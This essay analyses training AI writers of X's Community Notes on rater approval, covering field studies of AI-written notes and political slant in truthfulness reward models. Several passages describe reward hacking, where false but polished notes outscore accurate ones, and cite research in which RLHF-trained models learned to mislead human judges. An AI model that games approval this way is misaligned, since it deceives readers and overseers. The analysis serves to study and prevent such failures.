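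No published training run appears to have used the expected note intercept as its reward. X's terms, which forbid developers from training foundation models on the company's content, may have discouraged outsiders. The closest example is CN Grok, one of the two models behind X's own AI writer, the Community Writer. According to *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, X trained this version of Grok further on Community Notes data to write notes people find helpful. X has not said which training algorithm or reward it used.

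In Collaborative Notes, which X introduced in February 2026, Grok drafts a note, contributors rate it and suggest changes, and Grok rewrites it. Rewriting a note does not by itself change the model, although Keith Coleman of X described the process to Engadget as "continuous learning from community feedback" (*X's latest Community Notes experiment allows AI to write the first draft*, 2026).

*How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* examined 19,146 versions of these notes. Grok was most likely to adopt suggestions that corrected facts or added context, and suggestions that challenged a note's main claim improved its score the most. A written objection identifies what is wrong with a draft, which a single reward number cannot do. But collaborative notes reached Helpful status less often than notes written by people alone or by AI alone, partly because few people took part.

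In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) use the name RLCF differently, for training on citation counts. They built 720,341 pairs of scientific papers, matched by field and date, and trained models to predict which paper in each pair had more citations. The larger of their two main models improved from 69.7% to 82.7% accuracy. They then used such a model to provide the reward for training another model to propose research ideas. Other models judged its ideas to have more potential impact than those it proposed before this training.

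The experiment shows that a model can learn to predict what a community approves of well enough for a developer to use its predictions to train another model. The experiment is not evidence about RLCF on Community Notes, because it involved neither bridging nor notes. Citations are also a poor measure of truth, because researchers cite some papers to refute them.

### When a false note earns the higher reward

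Suppose a model writes two drafts for the same post. The accurate draft includes a fact that camp Q dislikes. The other draft is false but polished and offends nobody.

| Draft | Predicted rating from P | Predicted rating from Q | Expected intercept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.45 |
| Polished but false | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.50 |

Both drafts would pass the 0.40 threshold for display, but training favours the false one. This can happen even if the reward model predicted every rating correctly, because the reward measures approval and has no separate term for truth.

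The difference of 0.05 looks too small to matter. But group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the training method that Tong and colleagues used, compares each draft's reward with the other drafts for the same prompt:

advantage = (reward − group's mean reward) / group's standard deviation.

The mean reward here is 0.475 and the standard deviation is 0.025, so the accurate draft gets an advantage of −1 and the false one +1. The advantages would have been the same if the rewards had been 0 and 0.50. Dividing by the standard deviation gives a slight preference among raters as much weight in training as a strong one.

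Developers usually add a penalty that keeps the model close to its starting point. In theory, the best policy under such a penalty multiplies each draft's original probability by e^(r/β), where r is the reward and β is the strength of the penalty, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. Suppose the model originally writes the accurate draft 90% of the time and the false one 10% of the time, and the false draft's reward is 0.05 higher. With β at 0.05, the accurate draft's share falls to 77%. With β at 0.01, it falls to 6%. The labels are the same in both cases, so a developer cannot tell how much harm a flaw in them will do without knowing the strength of the penalty.

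Choosing the highest-scoring of several drafts has a similar effect without any training. If 2% of a model's drafts are false but polished enough to outscore every accurate one, such a draft will be chosen 6% of the time from three drafts, 15% from eight, and 87% from 100. Real systems work at the lower end of this range. The Community Writer takes up to three drafts from each of its two models. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), a study of sycophancy, sampled eight answers to each prompt during training and had a larger model score them from 1 to 5.

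This kind of selection also weakens the argument for bridging. In the earlier example, Q accepted 50% of the true claims that flattered P and 5% of the false ones, so a claim that Q accepted had a 91% chance of being true. Those rates apply to claims that people wrote without tailoring them to Q. If a model learned to phrase false claims so that Q accepted 25% of them, the chance would fall to 67%. Similarly, the 97% accuracy of a sample of vaccine notes from 2022 and 2023 reflects the people writing notes at that time, and may not hold for a model trained to get its notes accepted.

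Li and colleagues call this danger "helpfulness hacking". They expect it to grow as models improve, because a capable model can assemble what looks like solid evidence for almost any claim. They did not test this risk.

An experiment outside Community Notes supports the concern. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained models on human approval in the usual way, without instructing them to deceive. The models answered questions about long texts and programming problems, and people had a few minutes to decide whether each answer was correct. After training, the models were better at convincing these judges but no better at the tasks. The rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by 24.1% on the reading questions and 18.3% on the programs.

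Conditions on X differ from those in the experiment in ways that could help or hurt. Dozens of raters may judge a false note there, some of whom know the subject, and the algorithm raises its threshold when an unexpected number of them choose "Incorrect". But nobody pays those raters to check, and they can approve a note without opening its sources. The experiment shows that training on approval can make errors harder to spot, but it doesn't estimate how often this would happen to notes.

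### Bland notes and possible repairs

Li and colleagues also worry that models would settle on one "optimally inoffensive" style. A bland note can be true but, like a Supernote, may win support by leaving out the disputed point. For example, one note on the rumour about Spencer Pratt's votes in Los Angeles could state that county records contradict it, while another could explain only that counties report their results in batches. The second would probably please more raters but would not correct the rumour. A model trained on many such comparisons would learn to avoid saying that popular falsehoods are false.

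To counter blandness, Li and colleagues suggest rewarding drafts that are new in style or that approach the research differently. This could make notes more varied, but it wouldn't make them more accurate, because a false note can be novel too. They also suggest having two AI systems debate a note in front of the raters, one attacking its sources and logic and the other defending it. This is more relevant to truth because it would make the ratings themselves better informed, provided the raters read the debate and the better argument is also the correct one.

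Rewarding only drafts whose headline score passed the 0.40 threshold would remove the incentive to improve from 0.45 to 0.50, since both scores would earn the same reward. Worse, an accurate draft at 0.38 would earn nothing, while a false one at 0.41 would earn the full reward.

A developer could instead pay the reward only if a separate check finds that the evidence supports the draft. If the check passes 95% of accurate drafts and 20% of false ones, the accurate draft's expected reward is 0.95 × 0.45, or about 0.43, against 0.10 for the false draft. At first, this reverses the preference for the false draft. But continued training would teach the model to write more of the false drafts that the checker misses, because those still earn a reward. The developer would have to keep testing the checker on new claims with established answers.

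Keeping what a model learns from feedback separate from what it uses as evidence also helps. *Better with Experience* (2026) describes a system for health notes that consults its stored past attempts when it writes a new one. These memories guide where it searches, how it words the note and when it stops, but it never uses them as evidence for a claim. It can also abstain if the sources are too weak. A writer trained only on the expected intercept would lack this separation, because everything it learned would come from what raters had approved.

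### What AI note writers have shown on X

X opened Community Notes to AI writers in September 2025 through a public interface. The results show how favorably raters judge AI-written notes and suggest some of the reasons.

For *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) ran their own AI note writer for three months from November 2025. One model, Grok-4-fast, gathered evidence, and another, GPT-5-mini, decided whether to write a note and drafted it. They trained neither model on ratings, but they discarded drafts that scored poorly on X's model for predicting raters' reactions. The AI writer published 1,614 notes on 1,597 posts. Li and Bakker used 108,169 ratings to compare these notes with 1,332 that people wrote on the same set of posts.

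X displayed 13.1% of the AI notes and 18.0% of the human ones. That comparison is unfair to the AI writer, which had access to posts only after enough users had flagged them. On posts that had both kinds of note, 66% of the human notes came first, and the human notes had a median of 51 ratings, compared with 22 for the AI notes. Li and Bakker therefore recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post. The AI notes then averaged 0.21 and the human notes 0.18, a small but statistically significant difference. When the same person rated an AI note and a human note on one post, the ratings tied 71.0% of the time. The AI note was rated higher in 15.8% of these comparisons and the human note in 13.2%.

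Li and Bakker conclude that AI notes did better across the political spectrum, but their figures show a lopsided advantage. On a scale from 0 to 1, AI notes gained about 0.10 among neutral and left-leaning raters and only 0.01 among right-leaning ones. Their main model gives the advantage for a rater with viewpoint f as

0.104 − 0.087f − 0.190f².

This reaches zero at about f = 0.55, so the model predicts that raters further to the right preferred human notes. A fitted curve is least reliable at its ends, but the appeal to the two camps does not look equal.

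On posts with both AI and human notes, raters more often ticked good sources as a reason for liking the AI notes (58.2% against 51.2%), and critics less often called them argumentative or biased (15.4% against 22.3%). The tag closest to accuracy is "Incorrect". Among ratings that were less than fully favourable, it appeared in 24.0% of those on AI notes and 22.6% of those on human notes, a difference that chance could easily produce. These figures suggest that tone and sourcing contributed more to the AI notes' advantage than fewer perceived errors did. They do not prove that raters thought the two kinds of note equally accurate overall, because AI notes received fewer unfavourable ratings in the first place.

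The AI notes also cited somewhat more credible sources, according to outside ratings. On a scale from 0 to 2, their sources averaged 1.66, compared with 1.53 for those cited by human notes. However, the ratings covered only 58% of the links in AI notes and 38% of the links in human notes, and a credible source does not always support the note that cites it.

The second field study, R Street's *AI Writers on Community Notes*, came out in June 2026. R Street is an American think tank that favours limited government, and it uses the results to argue against regulating content moderation. The study covers all 423,915 notes in the public data from September 2025 to March 2026. Twenty-four AI accounts wrote 31,464 of them.

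| Study and measure | AI notes | Human notes | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and Bakker: displayed | 13.1% | 18.0% | Approval |
| Li and Bakker: score from people who rated every note on a post | 0.21 | 0.18 | Approval |
| Li and Bakker: credibility of cited sources (0 to 2) | 1.66 | 1.53 | Source quality |
| R Street: displayed | 18.0% | 8.9% | Approval |
| R Street: Helpful, among notes with a verdict | 88.8% | 68.5% | Approval |

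The two studies found opposite results on whether X displayed AI or human notes more often, and the choice of posts probably explains much of the difference. R Street compared all AI notes with all human notes, including the many human notes about cryptocurrency spam, which AI writers rarely address. Li and Bakker compared notes on posts that their AI writer had chosen. Human notes on those posts succeeded 18.0% of the time, about twice the human average in R Street's data. Both human and AI notes may succeed more often on the posts available to AI writers.

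R Street measures quality by the share of notes with a verdict that were rated Helpful. About 80% of the AI notes never reached a verdict, so that share leaves them out. R Street also estimates that about 6,193 of 7,040 under-reviewed AI notes would be displayed if enough people rated them. This assumes that the under-reviewed notes would do as well as those that passed, which is doubtful if raters are drawn to posts where a note is clearly useful.

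Neither study systematically checked whether the notes were true, but R Street looked at examples of AI notes that raters had rejected and found that they were often accurate but beside the point. One correctly explained the origin of a character in a meme when the post was only a joke. "Note not needed" was the most common complaint about AI notes in R Street's data, and Li and Bakker found that raters made it more often about AI notes than about human ones. A developer who used these rejections as "false" labels would often be training a model on true statements labeled as false.

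### Pressure without training

X's rules favor AI writers that win raters' approval, even if nobody trains them on ratings. The number of notes a writer may submit each day depends on its hit rate, which is its Helpful notes minus its Not Helpful notes, divided by all its notes, excluding those with very few ratings. A hit rate of 10% allows 50 notes a day, and 20% allows 500. If no notes are rated Not Helpful, doubling the hit rate from 10% to 20% therefore raises the number of Helpful notes a writer can produce from five a day to 100. Writers that choose subjects on which raters tend to agree end up supplying most of the notes readers see.

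DiResta, who described how none of the notes on the Los Angeles rumour appeared, has since faced this pressure herself. She built an AI writer to correct false claims about US elections, and she approves each note before it goes out. One note correcting a widely shared false story about a politician's health received five ratings. People and bots had proposed more than a hundred notes on the most prominent posts with that story, and about 2% were rated Helpful when she checked.

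Her bot now also writes about health, partly to raise its output and success rate. Notes on harmless topics such as the causes of body odour do well, while notes reporting that studies have found COVID vaccines safe get a hostile reception. This is one developer's experience, and she judges the accuracy of her own notes, although public records support her on the Los Angeles rumour.

The Community Writer responds to the same incentives on a far larger scale. In June 2026, it wrote 41% of proposed notes and 52% of those rated Helpful. A model trained on past outcomes first predicts which posts will get a Helpful note, and it passes only 17% of the posts in the largest feed. The system can also delete a note after as few as three ratings.

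These steps save raters' time, which is X's stated purpose, but they probably also remove accurate notes on divisive posts before many people have judged them. Some of the other filters check evidence. One compares screenshots of the post with screenshots of the cited pages, and rejects a note about a misused video unless the source contains the same video. But X evaluates the system by its Helpful notes, its speed and its use of ratings, so the published results do not show how often its notes are wrong. If one system writes half of the notes readers see, any mistake it keeps making will appear in many labels.

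### Political slant in a truthfulness reward

Training on truth labels can have side effects even when the labels are correct. In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) trained reward models to prefer true statements to false ones. The statements came from four collections, including school science questions and claims that people had checked against Wikipedia. The researchers built the reward models on open language models of three sizes, from 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

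The reward models then scored 13,855 pairs of political statements, each with a left-leaning and a right-leaning statement on the same topic. They tended to score the left-leaning statement higher, and the larger models did so more strongly. The lean was greatest on climate, energy and labour unions, and weakest or reversed on taxes and the death penalty. Existing reward models trained on people's preferences between answers leaned the same way.

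Fulay and colleagues checked the truthfulness data for explicitly political content and for telling stylistic features, but neither seemed to account for the left lean. Another possible explanation is that GPT-3.5, the older OpenAI model that wrote the test pairs, made the left-leaning statements sound more measured or more factual. On climate, the left-leaning statement may also rest on a better-supported factual claim, in which case favoring it would partly mean favoring truth. That would fit the weaker lean on the death penalty, where the dispute is mainly about values.

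The lean could also come from the text used to pretrain the models. If factual writing and left-leaning writing share vocabulary or sources in that text, training a model to prefer factual writing could also make it prefer left-leaning writing. Larger models pick up more of these associations, which would fit the effect of model size. The experiment cannot separate these explanations, and several could be true.

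The possible causes of the political lean call for different remedies. If the test pairs are at fault, the reward model may need no repair. If the cause is an association in the original text, a politically balanced pool of raters will not remove it, because hardly anyone disputes the answers to school science questions. A developer could learn more by pairing true statements with false alternatives and checking whether the reward model picks the true one as often when it pleases the left as when it pleases the right. The two sets of true statements would need to be equally well supported. If the model were less accurate for one side, its bias would be damaging truthfulness. If it were equally accurate for both but still favoured one party's policies, it should not be used to score policy opinions.

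In later work at Stanford, *Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models Through User Evaluations*, Westwood, Grimmer and Hall (2025) asked 10,007 Americans to judge the slant of answers from 24 models to 30 political questions. On 18 of the questions, people perceived nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning. Both Democrats and Republicans perceived a left-leaning slant on average. When the researchers instructed the models to be neutral, people found the answers less slanted.

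This study tested finished chatbots, so its results make it less likely that the lean is peculiar to small experimental reward models. They do not show that training on truth caused the slant, because the chatbots had also been trained on human preferences and their companies' guidelines. The study also did not measure accuracy. Developers can reasonably try to reduce perceived slant on policy questions, but on factual questions perceived slant is another measure of user approval. If many users saw a flat denial of the Los Angeles rumour as partisan, a model rewarded for seeming neutral would learn to hedge about it. A developer who trains for perceived neutrality therefore needs to test the model on settled political facts before and after training, to check that it does not give fewer correct answers.
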